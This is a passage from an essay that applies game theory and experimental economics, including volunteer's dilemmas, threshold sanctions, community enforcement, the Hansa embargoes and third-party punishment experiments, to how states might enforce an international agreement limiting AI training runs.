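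Diekmann thought this implausible and tested it on students in Mannheim, who made choices for money. In one pairing, either player could produce a benefit of 100 points for each of them, at a cost of 10 points to one player or 50 to the other. In equilibrium, half of the low-cost players and a tenth of the high-cost players would abstain. In the experiment, 5% of the low-cost players and 81% of the high-cost players did. People evidently expected the player with the obvious advantage to act. But in groups of five, where the advantaged player paid 40 points and the rest paid 50, 70% of the advantaged players abstained, compared with 44% of the others. So a bystander with far lower costs may solve the problem, but one with only a small advantage in a larger group may not act.

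States may also be unsure how much other states would lose by acting. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies a game in which that loss may differ between players. It finds that the average member does better as the group grows, even where the chance of success does not rise steadily. A larger group is more likely to include someone who would lose little by acting.

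Governments can talk before they act, and Diekmann's original paper finds a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when communication is free. But the talks would be about who should act, so each state would have an incentive to exaggerate its own costs. Talks would also take time, and B could finish a forbidden run within days. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, suggests taking turns, as Florida scrub jays do when they keep watch for predators. Each member then bears the cost *c* only once in every *n* occasions. A rota could settle in advance who acts, but it requires states to expect further violations and to trust that the next state will take its turn.

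The analysis so far assumes that a state's cost is the same however many others join it. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) models a cost that falls steeply with each additional volunteer. In its formula, if one state acting alone bears a cost of a quarter of *b*, two states acting together bear a sixteenth of *b* each. The chance that nobody acts is then below 1% for groups of two, five or twenty. Larger groups still do worse when the cost of acting alone is high enough.

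Amir and colleagues use naval patrols against pirates as an example, and the campaign off Somalia fits their model fairly well. According to The Conversation's *Somali piracy, once an unsolvable security threat, has almost completely stopped*, the pirates had attacked ships of all five permanent members of the Security Council. France led the military action, the United States led on strategy, and 18 member states of the European Union and NATO contributed ships. War on the Rocks reports that piracy is returning and argues that nobody can rebuild the coalition because the United States and NATO now have more pressing concerns. Unlike pirates, a superpower can retaliate against a government's exports, and it can concentrate that retaliation on one member of a coalition. Having partners would then not reduce the harm to that member at all.

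### When sanctions need several states

If B can buy the same equipment elsewhere, a ban by C alone achieves nothing. Suppose sanctions work only if at least *k* of the *n* states join, and that joining costs *c* even if too few others do. C's decision matters only when exactly *k* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 states join. Game theorists then call C pivotal. If each of the others joins with probability *p*, the probability that C is pivotal is

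C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where the first term counts the ways of choosing *k* − 1 states from *n* − 1. Joining pays if *b* times this probability is more than *c*.

Suppose sanctions need six of ten states to succeed, and each state other than C joins with probability one half. C's choice then decides the outcome in 126 of 512 equally likely cases, or about 25% of the time, so C gains from joining only if its benefit from successful sanctions, *b*, exceeds about 4.1 times its cost of joining, *c*. A state that would gain three times its cost from successful sanctions would still stay out, because it would too often bear the cost of sanctions that failed anyway or would have succeeded without it.

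*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that such a game has at most two stable outcomes if the states all behave alike. Nobody joining is always stable, because a single state cannot succeed alone. The other outcome exists only if the cost of joining is low enough. With ten states, a threshold of six and *b* equal to 5*c*, each state joins with probability 0.67 in the better outcome, and sanctions succeed about 80% of the time. If states expect each other to join with a probability below about 0.44, each does better by staying out, and support collapses. If they expect a probability slightly above that, each does better by joining, and support grows until the probability reaches 0.67.

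In the better outcome, sanctions succeed less often as more states become able to join, because each state can more easily imagine enough others imposing them. If sanctions still need six states but 20 could join, they succeed only about 52% of the time, and with more than 22 the better outcome disappears. This supports the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups serve their common interest less well. However, Nöldeke and Peña note that the results change considerably when states have private information about costs and benefits.

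Communication helps more here than when one punisher is enough. If six named states announce that they will join, each knows that the sanctions will fail without it, so joining is in its interest whenever *b* is greater than *c*. Each would still prefer to be one of the four left off the list, but all ten are better off with the list than with no sanctions.

The middle-power coalition also reduces the risk by requiring no sanctions from its signatories until enough states have signed. In the model, this is like refunding the cost when too few states join. With ten states, a threshold of six and an even chance that each other state joins, a refund lowers the required benefit from 4.1*c* to about 2*c*. Joining can be worthwhile even when few others seem likely to join, because a state loses nothing if too few sign. This protection ends once the agreement takes effect. If a violation then occurs,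 each member must decide whether to impose the promised sanctions, and one that does will not recover its lost exports if the others fail to act.

### How different penalties add up

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. Only the largest contribution counts in a best-shot case, while all contributions add up in a summation case. In a weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines the result, so every member has a veto. When each state can only join or stay out, *k* = 1 is the best-shot case and *k* = *n* is the weakest-link case.

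Enforcing an AI agreement could involve all three. Publishing evidence is close to best-shot, because one government with a convincing image of B's data center can inform everyone. Import bans add up, because each country that closes its market reduces B's sales further. A chip embargo is closer to weakest-link, because if nine suppliers stop selling and one sells B 10,000 chips, B has enough for the forbidden run.

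Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) that free riding would be worst in best-shot cases and least serious in weakest-link cases, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. An embargo is a weakest-link case, because a supplier cannot hope that another supplier will make up for its sales to B. This helps if all the suppliers want the embargo to succeed, but a single supplier that cares more about the revenue than about the agreement can still undo the work of the rest.

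For the summation case, *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why the largest member tends to pay more than its share. Its example is an alliance of Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, in which both benefit from all the defense that either buys. The same reasoning applies to sanctions. Suppose each unit of sanctions costs 1, and Big Atlantis gains 10 divided by the amount already in place from one more unit, while Little Atlantis gains 5 divided by that amount. Big Atlantis adds sanctions until there are 10 units. Little Atlantis would have stopped at 5, so it contributes nothing. If they counted their gains together, they would continue to 15 units.

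Now suppose that Big Atlantis is the violator and only small states remain. Whether there is one of them or ten, they impose only 5 units in total, because no single state then gains enough to justify imposing another. Ten small states that counted their gains together would impose 50. This result assumes that each state ignores the benefits to others. It matters for disputes between superpowers because the member with the strongest reason to enforce may be the accused, and adding more small states does not make up for its absence.

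Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on NATO's budgets for 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the fourteen members, the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defense had a moderate rank correlation of 0.49. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share. Olson and Zeckhauser mention its effort to suppress Angola's independence movement as an example of spending for a purely national purpose. One year of figures from one alliance cannot separate such motives from the effect of size.

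Enforcers free ride less when contributing also brings them a private benefit. A government with its own AI industry may be glad of a reason to exclude B's services. But it would have that motive even if B were innocent, so its sanctions would be more likely and would do less to make B comply.

Olson and Zeckhauser also make an exception for all-out war and extreme insecurity, when states may not cut their efforts as allies do more. Britain's war effort did not decline as American strength grew between 1941 and 1944. Governments that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence might behave the same way. In less extreme conditions, the small members of an alliance have the better bargaining position, because the large member would lose most by carrying out a threat to stop contributing.

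### One arbiter or many bystanders

An arbiter with sole authority to punish cannot leave the task to anyone else, so it will act whenever its gain exceeds its cost, as a lone bystander would. But states usually want an arbiter with no stake in the dispute, and such a body gains little from punishing B. If its gain falls just short of its cost, it will never act, whereas at least one of five bystanders will act 82% of the time when each one's cost is a quarter of its gain.

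Member states can give the arbiter a reason to act by paying its staff, judging them on their work and backing their decisions. This brings back second-order free riding, because each member would like the others to provide the money and support. But members may find it easier to agree on a budget in advance, when no one knows who will break the agreement, than to agree on sanctions after someone has.

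B can also try to prevent punishment with bribes or threats. If there is one arbiter, B has to win over only that one. If sanctions need *k* of *n* bystanders, B has to get *n* − *k* + 1 of them to stay out. With ten bystanders, B must win over all ten if one is enough to impose sanctions, five if six must join, and only one if all must join. A unanimity rule is even easier for B to block than a single arbiter, because B can choose whichever state is easiest to win over. If B held a seat on MIRI's Executive Council, it would not have to win over anyone.

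The total bribe B needs also differs. A state gives up *b* − *c* by staying out when its participation would have decided the outcome, so a bribe has to be worth at least that much to it. If *b* is 4*c*, B has to offer 3*c* to stop an arbiter with the same stake as a bystander, a total of 15*c* to stop a group of ten that needs six members, and a total of 30*c* to stop ten bystanders when any one is enough.

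B may not have to pay in full, because it can also influence what states believe about each other. If one punisher is enough, a rumor that B has bought off the other bystanders makes C more willing to act, because C expects nobody else to. If sanctions need six of ten states, the same rumor makes C less willing, because it expects them to fail. In the earlier example with *b* equal to 5*c*, B only has to convince the group that each member is less than about 44% likely to join.

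Bystanders can partly make up for the ones B has won over. Suppose any one of five states can punish B, *c* is a quarter of *b*, and B has a 30% chance of winning over each state. The states know these odds but not who has given in. Those that haven't given in then act more often, just enough to keep each state's overall chance of abstaining at 71%, so the chance that nobody acts remains 18%. An arbiter with the same stake would fail 30% of the time, and would do better than the five bystanders only if B's chance of winning it over were below 18%. This assumes that B succeeds or fails with each state independently. But a superpower could threaten to cut off every country that depends on its AI models, and one such threat might deter the whole group.

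An arbiter could rule on the violation and then name the states that should punish it. If one punisher is enough and every state expects the unnamed ones not to act, the named state gains by acting as long as *b* exceeds *c*. If sanctions need six states, the arbiter can name six. The arbiter would not need a market or chips of its own, only a list that every state treats as settled. But B would also learn from the list which states to threaten.

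## How repeated dealings can discipline both violators and enforcers

A state that expects to deal with the same governments for decades has a reason to punish that the one-off models leave out. If C looks away when B cheats, other states may trust C less and offer it worse terms for years. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that punishing B would cost C a single loss of 10, while looking away would cost it standing worth 1 in every later period. C's choice then depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor *d*, the value today of one unit that arrives next period. Standing worth *v* per period has a total value of *v*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), so C will punish at a cost of *c* if

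*c* ≤ *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

With *d* at 0.95, the right-hand side is 19, and C punishes.

The formula assumes that other governments learn that C shirked, can tell shirking from honest doubt about B's guilt, and have their own reasons to treat C worse. Much of the theory of repeated games is about how a group could meet those conditions.

### Punishment by strangers

In a small group, victims can punish cheats themselves, because they will meet again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied larger communities whose members keep changing partners, where a cheat may never see the victim again. He showed that cooperation can survive if other members punish the cheat, a practice economists call community enforcement.

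Honest dealing can survive even when people know only what has happened to them. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating later partners, who then cheat others, until the cheating reaches the person who started it. The prospect of this contagion deters the first offense. But Kandori acknowledged that the arrangement is brittle, because a small disturbance can destroy honest dealing throughout the community. In an AI agreement, contagion would mean that one forbidden training run leads other states to start their own, and a false report of a run could have the same effect.

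Kandori's other main result, which the blogger yyasuda (2005) summarizes, is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each member carries a label that the group updates by a fixed rule. With such labels, other states could tell whether C had broken its word or had refused to deal with a state in bad standing. Someone has to keep the labels accurate, and in the best-known model, a judge with no power to punish does this.

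### A judge who keeps records

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from across Europe met at the fairs of Champagne and often promised to deliver goods or pay later. A merchant who broke such a promise might already be far away. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge could make such a merchant pay without being able to seize him or his goods.

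In their model, two honest traders each gain 1 from an exchange, but either can gain more by cheating. If everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, no judge would be necessary. A cheat's next partner would punish him, and a trader who failed to do so would be punished in turn. If a trader who cheats an honest partner gains 2 and the victim loses 1, a discount factor of one half is enough to keep everyone honest. But if partners never meet twice and know nothing of each other's past, everyone always cheats.

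The judge, whom Milgrom and colleagues call the law merchant, supplies the missing information. Before an exchange, each trader pays a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments, and they deal honestly only if neither has. A victim of cheating can then pay to bring a complaint. The judge establishes the facts and awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay them, the judgment stays on his record and nobody will trade with him.

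Each step must benefit the trader who takes it. Traders pay to ask about their partners because only those who have asked may complain later. The damages must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose all future trade. In one of the paper's examples, an honest exchange earns 1, cheating earns 7, asking about a partner costs 1/3, and half of what the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6 to the cheat. He will therefore pay 6 to clear his name, which cancels his extra profit from cheating. The victim receives 3, just enough to cover the cost of the complaint.

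An AI agency could work in a similar way. It would publish a list of states with unresolved violations, and chip suppliers would check the list before shipping. B could get off the list by surrendering chips or admitting inspectors. This arrangement fails if B values one more training run more than all its future chip purchases, because no penalty is then both large enough to deter the run and small enough for B to accept.

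Boycotts are also easier in the model than they would be for C. A trader in the model loses nothing by turning away a known cheat, because he would have been cheated anyway. C can still gain from selling to B by demanding payment in advance, so B's bad record alone gives C no reason to refuse. To have a reason, C must also expect other states to hold the sale against it.

The model assumes that the judge always discovers who cheated, which is the hardest task in a dispute over a data center. It does allow for some corruption. If the judge threatens to give an honest trader a bad record unless he pays, the trader expects further demands after the first payment, so he refuses and stays away, and the judge loses his fee. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a bad record, and they did not solve that problem. A superpower that had broken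 an agreement would have a strong reason to offer such a bribe.

Historians dispute that the fairs worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there, not private arrangements among merchants. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015), the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Milgrom and colleagues themselves wrote that the judge might be a local official and that the fair's authorities would imprison a merchant caught cheating there. The model's logic doesn't depend on the history, but the fairs are poor evidence that a record can keep states honest when nobody backs it with force.

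### Embargoes that members wanted to break

The closest medieval parallel to a dispute with a superpower is one in which the violator was a ruler whom no single merchant could resist. Foreign merchants brought a town revenue, but its ruler could rob them or let a mob do so. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds solved this problem by enabling rulers to commit to protecting foreigners.

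A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the reasoning. Once trade has grown to its most profitable level, the ruler earns almost nothing from one additional merchant, so he loses little if he robs that merchant and the merchant stays away. Only a boycott by merchants he has not robbed would deter him. But merchants are tempted to break a boycott. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler, who can offer good terms to anyone willing to return. Merchants can believe he will keep to those terms because he now needs the trade.

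In 1280, German merchants and most of the other foreign traders in Bruges moved their business to nearby Aardenburg in protest at repeated abuses. They returned two years later under a new agreement, which Bruges honored for the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but ignored for the Germans. The German merchants' local association included only those present in the town, so it could not stop other Germans from coming to trade during an embargo.

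The German towns then developed ways to discipline each other. When they embargoed Norway in 1284 for plundering a ship, they posted vessels in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns expelled its merchants from every German trading post abroad. The Germans embargoed Bruges on their own between 1307 and 1309, and succeeded. During another embargo of Bruges in 1358, the league of German towns known as the Hansa threatened to permanently exclude any member that broke the embargo. Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, a member, and Kampen, a non-member. Only Kampen accepted, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

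The middle-power coalition faces the same threat from a superpower. History suggests that its members would need to value the group's benefits more than anything the violator can offer. Guilds often had exclusive trading rights at home, and a merchant who broke an embargo risked losing his share of them. Access to a shared computing cluster could give a small state a similar reason to comply today, though the state would have to value it more than access to American or Chinese models. A chip embargo may also fail if even one member defects, while the Hansa could tolerate Kampen's defection.

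The exclusive rights that may have kept merchants loyal have also made guilds unpopular with some historians. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes guilds as a way for merchants and political elites to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. The book chapter argues that this account doesn't explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants form guilds, which the rulers must have gained something from. A guild might have protected its members abroad while exploiting its neighbors at home, and a club of chip suppliers could do the same.

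von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, object to the model itself. They argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members for breaking embargoes. If they are right, the expulsion of Bremen mattered less than the Greif account suggests. The Bruges episodes cannot settle the question, because the towns became larger, richer and better organized over the same decades.

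### Why effective enforcers should punish alone

The merchants in these models both trade and punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, add a specialized enforcer, whose only role is to punish and who also needs an incentive to do so. They look for the arrangement that sustains the most cooperation.

In the simplest version, each ordinary member chooses a contribution *x*, which lowers its own payoff by *x* and raises that of every other member, including the enforcer, by *f*(*x*). After seeing the contributions, the enforcer can punish any member. Punishment at level *y* lowers the enforcer's payoff by *y* and the target's by *g*(*y*). The group repeats this every period. If it met only once, nobody would contribute or punish.

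A group without an enforcer does best by threatening that if anyone shirks, nobody will ever contribute again. If *m* is one less than the number of members, this threat sustains a contribution that satisfies

*x* = *d* × *m* × *f*(*x*).

When there is an enforcer, it can punish a violator once, after which everyone resumes contributing. If it fails to punish, all contributions stop for good. The highest contribution and punishment that this arrangement can sustain satisfy

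*x* = *g*(*y*) and *y* = *d*/(1 − *d*) × *m* × *f*(*x*).

The second equation has the same form as C's choice at the start of this section. The enforcer accepts a one-time loss and in return keeps the benefits of cooperation.

The main theorem is that the enforcer should punish alone if, at every level of effort it might use, one more unit of effort does the violator at least one unit of harm. If the other members also punished the violator by withholding their contributions for a while, the enforcer would lose out too, because it benefits from those contributions. Each unit of benefit withheld hurts the violator by one unit, but it also makes the enforcer willing to put one unit less effort into punishment. If that unit of effort would have done more than one unit of harm, the violator ends up better off.

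The following illustrative figures apply the model to three states with *f*(*x*) = 10√*x* and a discount factor of 0.25. The best possible contribution would be 100 per state.

| Arrangement | Contribution if each unit of enforcement does 1.2 units of harm | Contribution if it does 0.2 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer, three contributors | 25 | 25 |
| Enforcer punishes alone | 64 | 1.8 |
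| Enforcer punishes, and the other contributor withholds for one period | 56 | 11 |

An effective enforcer works best alone, but a weak one needs the community's help. In this example, the group would do even better if the weak enforcer became an ordinary contributor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that a group is better off without an enforcer when enforcement is weak enough. With these figures, the group is certain to be better off without one if a unit of enforcement effort does no more than half a unit of harm.

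Punishing each violation only once is also best. A violator that expected further punishment for the same offense would have less reason to start cooperating again, and its renewed cooperation is part of the enforcer's reward.

Relying on an enforcer also limits the damage from a single mistake. When compliance rests on the threat that cooperation will collapse, one violation, or one false finding of a violation, ends cooperation. With an enforcer, collapse requires a violation and then a failure to punish it. If each happened independently 5% of the time, cooperation would break down after one period in 400 instead of one in 20.

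The theorem holds when every member sees everything that happens. For the case where members see only part of it, Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove the weaker result that one-time punishment by enforcers still sustains more cooperation than contagion does if enforcement is effective enough or members are patient enough.

But the threat that disciplines the enforcer may not be believable. If the United States failed to punish a violator, the remaining members of an AI agreement would be supposed to abandon their own limits, even if they thought this might kill everyone. They would have a strong incentive to forgive the lapse and start again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge an earlier finding that contagion strategies are vulnerable to this kind of renegotiation, though they do not resolve the problem. Enforcers could instead punish each other, or answer to others above them, but the community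 would still have to discipline whoever is at the top.

### Strong and weak enforcers of an AI agreement

In this model, the strength of enforcement depends on everything an enforcer must spend and risk to investigate, pursue and punish a violator. If the United States and China jointly confronted a small country with a hidden cluster, they could do it great harm while spending and risking little themselves. The theory then favors leaving punishment to them. Other states would contribute by making the two powers' benefits from the agreement depend on whether they enforced it.

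The MIRI draft gives member states other than the enforcers little power to restrain them by threatening to stop cooperating, because these states normally have no vote on its Council and must give up their large chip clusters if they leave. The exit terms make it harder for members to cheat by withdrawing, but also harder to withdraw in protest at an enforcer that does nothing or abuses its position. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the threat of lost cooperation can restrain abuse as well as inaction, provided members can observe abuse as easily as a failure to punish.

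A superpower violator resembles the case where enforcement is weak. If the enforcer, C, loses 32 from sanctions and retaliation while doing 10 of harm to the violator, B, then B loses only about 0.3 units for each unit C loses. Under the theory, the better response is then to combine whatever punishment a capable rival can impose with action by the wider community.

How the community responds to a violation depends on whether it can exclude the violator alone. Restraint in training protects everyone, so states that answer B's violation by resuming their own training also endanger each other. But suppliers can deny B chips, market access and shared research while still providing them to everyone else. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when a group can single out the violator, weak enforcement should be combined with ostracism. So the wider community should respond to a superpower's violation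 by cutting off its supplies, while keeping its own promises about training. Each supplier must still decide whether a violation has taken place.

### A public ruling that triggers private punishment

Two suppliers willing to punish B might fail to act together because they disagree about what counts as training. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law*, study this problem using a seller and two buyers. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller can sometimes save money by delivering something that one of them considers worse than promised. Each buyer has its own idea of what counts as a broken promise, and nobody else can reliably predict that idea.

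Suppose a seller supplies two buyers each period at a price of 100, earns 40 on each honest sale, and could save 60 by delivering poorly to one of them. The discount factor is 0.95. If only the wronged buyer stays away for the next period, the seller loses 0.95 × 40 = 38, which is less than it saved. If both stay away, it loses 76, which is more than it saved. Deterring the poor delivery therefore requires the other buyer to join the boycott, and both buyers must know in advance what would trigger it.

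Even a third party with no power to punish can trigger a boycott by publicly classifying deliveries as wrongful or not. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, the second buyer joins the boycott, even though it loses money by doing so, to signal that it still finds the common rules worth enforcing. If it kept buying, the other buyer and the seller would conclude that joint boycotts were over, and the second buyer would lose its own protection against future poor deliveries.

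Each buyer has to expect the rulings to match its own complaints often enough to justify the expense. Hadfield and Weingast derive some familiar features of law from this requirement. The rules should be general and impersonal, so that each buyer expects to benefit, and stable, so that a boycott today is evidence of future behavior. Buyers also need an open procedure for getting their own grievances recognized.

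An AI agency could therefore strengthen enforcement just by ruling on disputed cases. If B admitted a run but denied that it broke the limit, a public ruling against B would give all suppliers the same signal to stop shipments. C might disagree with that ruling and still comply, because it wants others to comply with the next one. C would have less reason to comply if the United States and China could each block findings against themselves, since the rulings would then protect C only against smaller states.

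In this model, everyone can see the seller's conduct, and only its classification is in dispute. A ruling can settle whether a known run was legal but cannot reveal an undetected one. The model also has only two buyers, and both must join, so a single refusal ends all deterrence.

### When the future may be short

Each of these arrangements relies on later rewards and penalties, which the race for superintelligence threatens to remove. Suppose that each period carries a 10% chance that some state gains a decisive lead in AI, after which C's standing with other governments no longer matters. C's discount factor then falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. In the example at the start of this section, the largest loss that C would accept to protect its standing falls from 19 to about 5.9. C would still lose 10 by punishing B, so it shirks. A chance of just over 4% per period would be enough to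 make C shirk. These numbers are illustrative, but the loss that a patient state will accept falls steeply when it begins to doubt that the game will continue.

The same 10% chance that trade ends after each period also affects violators. The cheat in the law merchant example was willing to give up 6 to clear his name. With that chance, he would give up at most about 2.8, and the judge could no longer set damages high enough to deter cheating but low enough that the cheat would pay them.

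Enforcers who must take a large loss once are especially vulnerable to a shorter future. In the Acemoglu and Wolitzky model, if the benefits of cooperation stay the same and *d* falls from 0.95 to 0.855, the punishment an enforcer will carry out falls by 69%, while the contribution that the threat of general collapse can sustain falls by only 10%. Ordinary members who defect avoid the effort of cooperating in every later period, so a shorter future reduces both what they would gain and what they would lose. The enforcer takes the whole loss immediately, so a shorter future does not reduce it.

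C might still punish B if that would make a decisive lead less likely. Suppose C values the existing order at 5 per period, or 95 in total with *d* at 0.95. If C's chip ban alone reduced B's chance of ending that order by ten percentage points, the ban would be worth 9.5 to C, almost as much as it costs, before counting any effect on C's standing. But if B could buy the same chips from another supplier, the ban would hardly change B's chances, and C's main reason to punish would again be its reputation, which it may not need for long.

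## Laboratory experiments on third-party punishment

In the models of the last two sections, a bystander punishes only if it expects to gain something, such as a more reliable agreement or a better reputation. Over the past two decades, economists have run experiments in which one player can cheat another, and a third player, who has lost nothing, can give up money to punish the cheat. The players are anonymous and usually interact only once, so the third player gains nothing by punishing, but many punish anyway.

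### A single third party

Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published the standard experiment, which they ran with students in Zurich, in 2004. Two players each receive 10 points, which they can later exchange for money. Each can keep the points or send them to the other player, in which case the experimenters triple them. If both players send their points, each ends up with 30, and if both keep them, each ends up with 10. But whatever the other player does, a player ends up with 10 more points by keeping theirs than by sending them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which sending the points is cooperation and keeping them is defection.

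A third player had 40 points and decided how many to spend on punishing each of the other two players for every combination of their choices to cooperate or defect. Each point spent took 3 points from the target. Of the 24 third parties, 11 spent points to punish a defector whose partner had cooperated. The average across all 24 was 3.35 points, which took about 10 points from the defector, almost exactly what the defector had gained by defecting. When both players defected, only five of the 24 punished, and they did so lightly, so players who expected their partner to defect were clearly better off defecting too.

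Fehr and Fischbacher then compared third parties with victims. In one version of the game, players could punish their own partner, and in the other, only a player from a different pair. Players who had cooperated were about equally likely to punish a partner who had cheated them (69%) and a stranger who had cheated someone else (68%). But they spent an average of 9.2 points punishing the partner and only 3.7 punishing the stranger. Victims punished enough to make defection unprofitable, while a single third party did not. If governments behave similarly, C may condemn B's violation as readily as A does but do much less to punish it.

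Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that punishment may have failed to deter only because the experiment had a single third party. Fehr and Fischbacher thought so too, and expected that in real life several people would often be able to punish.

### Adding more punishers

In *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement*, Kamei (2018) tested this with 144 students at the University of York. They played almost the same game with one, two, four and ten third parties, in random order and without learning any results in between. Each punishment point again took 3 points from the target. Each third party decided without knowing what the others would do.

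| Third parties | Points each spent on a defector who exploited a cooperator | Points that defector lost | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 48% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 18 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 53% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 43 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 65% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 82 | 13.4 | −27.4 | 71% |

The expected payoffs include punishment and reflect how often players in each condition cooperated. Kamei did not collect money from anyone whose payoff fell below zero. With one or two third parties, defecting still earned more on average than cooperating, but with four it did not. Each third party spent about a third less on punishment in the largest group than when alone, but total spending was more than six times as high. The share of third parties who punished an exploiter stayed between 56% and 61%.

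The larger groups also punished far more than necessary. A player who exploited a cooperator gained only 10 points, so third parties could have wiped out the profit by spending four points in total, but groups of ten spent 27. Some third parties also punished players who had done nothing wrong. In the largest group, 18% spent points to punish a cooperator whose partner had also cooperated, perhaps out of confusion or spite. This punishment averaged less than one point per third party, but in total it cut the cooperators' earnings from 45 points to 22.

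In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, each bystander becomes much less likely to act as the group grows. The difference arises partly because one punisher in the volunteer's dilemma is enough to achieve everything the group wants. In Kamei's game the punishments added up, so each additional punisher harmed the defector further.

The motives also differ. Kamei's third parties received no money when a defector was punished, so a model of self-interest predicts that they would not punish. People who punish out of anger may not be satisfied when someone else does the punishing. Kamei cites an experiment by Casari and Luini in which some players could see how much punishment a free rider had already received before adding their own. Free riders received about as much punishment in total as when everyone punished at the same time.

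Kamei favors another explanation, that people try to do their share. He asked 48 more students, in groups with ten third parties, to guess how much the other third parties would spend on average. Those who expected others to spend one point more on punishing an exploiter spent about one point more themselves. A self-interested volunteer would spend less when expecting others to spend more. But Kamei acknowledges that people who enjoy punishing may assume that others enjoy it too, which would produce the same correlation.

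If governments also match what they expect others to do, a coalition could be strong or weak depending on what its members expect of each other. B could then discourage C from acting by spreading a rumor that the other states had given in, even where punishment by one state would be enough.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

Kamei's results do not show whether third parties would punish more if others could hold them to account. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) studied this in *Collective Sanction Enforcement* with 516 participants at two universities, one in Newcastle, England, and the other in Sonipat, northern India. Groups had either one third party or three. In another version, the three could see how much each of the others had punished and then spend points to punish them for it. Each point spent again took 3 points from the target.

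Kamei and colleagues chose the two countries because earlier research had linked tight extended-family networks in a society's past to less willingness to punish wrongs done to others. When there was only one third party, 83% of those in Newcastle punished a player who had exploited a cooperator, compared with 37% in Sonipat. Punishment averaged 4.1 points in Newcastle and 1.1 in Sonipat.

The next table shows the average payoff, after punishment, of a player whose partner cooperated. Without punishment, such a player would have received 72 for cooperating and 88 for defecting.

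| | Newcastle: cooperate | Newcastle: defect | Sonipat: cooperate | Sonipat: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third party | 70 | 76 | 72 | 84 |
| Three third parties | 68 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| Three who can punish each other | 64 | 58 | 64 | 72 |

In Newcastle, each third party punished less when there were three of them than when there was only one. Judging from the payoffs, each of the three spent about 2.4 points on punishing a player who had defected against a cooperator. This was a steeper fall than Kamei had found in York, though their combined spending was still nearly double that of a single third party. When the third parties could also punish each other, spending on punishing such a player recovered to about 3.3 points each. Defecting against a cooperator then clearly lost money, although defecting was still the better choice against a defector.

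Third parties in Newcastle used this power to enforce punishment. They paid to punish a peer in 55% of the cases where that peer had spent less than they themselves had spent on punishing an exploiter. They also punished almost half of the peers who had spent more than they had on punishing a cooperator. Most of these cases were hypothetical. Each third party responded to 30 situations, only one or two of which were real, and nobody knew which until the end.

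A threat to penalize a negligent enforcer directly, like the Hansa's threat to exclude towns that broke an embargo, is more credible than a threat to end all cooperation. The experiment suggests that some people will impose such a penalty even when they gain nothing. But the third parties in the experiment could see exactly how much the others had punished. If C ships chips to B and explains that it doubted the evidence, other suppliers cannot easily tell whether C is shirking.

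The same opportunity did not help in Sonipat, where defection remained the better choice. Third parties there also punished peers for letting exploiters off lightly, in 61% of cases, but were less consistent about punishing those who had targeted cooperators. An earlier version of the study, *Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2023), reported that the presence of others made Indian third parties punish significantly more, but the 2025 version finds no discernible effect on how they punished exploiters. The experiment covered only one university in each country, so it cannot establish that family structure caused the difference. It does show that the number of bystanders needed to deter cheating can vary a lot between populations.

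The stronger incentives in Newcastle also did not lead to more cooperation. The share of players who cooperated was 67% when there was one third party, 81% when there were three, and 63% when the three could punish each other, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Players chose before seeing how others punished, so they could not learn from experience that defecting had become costly.

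### Retaliation

In all these experiments, the third parties were safe from retaliation by the player they punished, but C would not be. If a defector in Kamei's game could retaliate at the same rate, they could spend 10 points to take 30 from one of the ten third parties, who each started with 40. A person willing to give up three points to punish a stranger might not be willing to risk losing 30.

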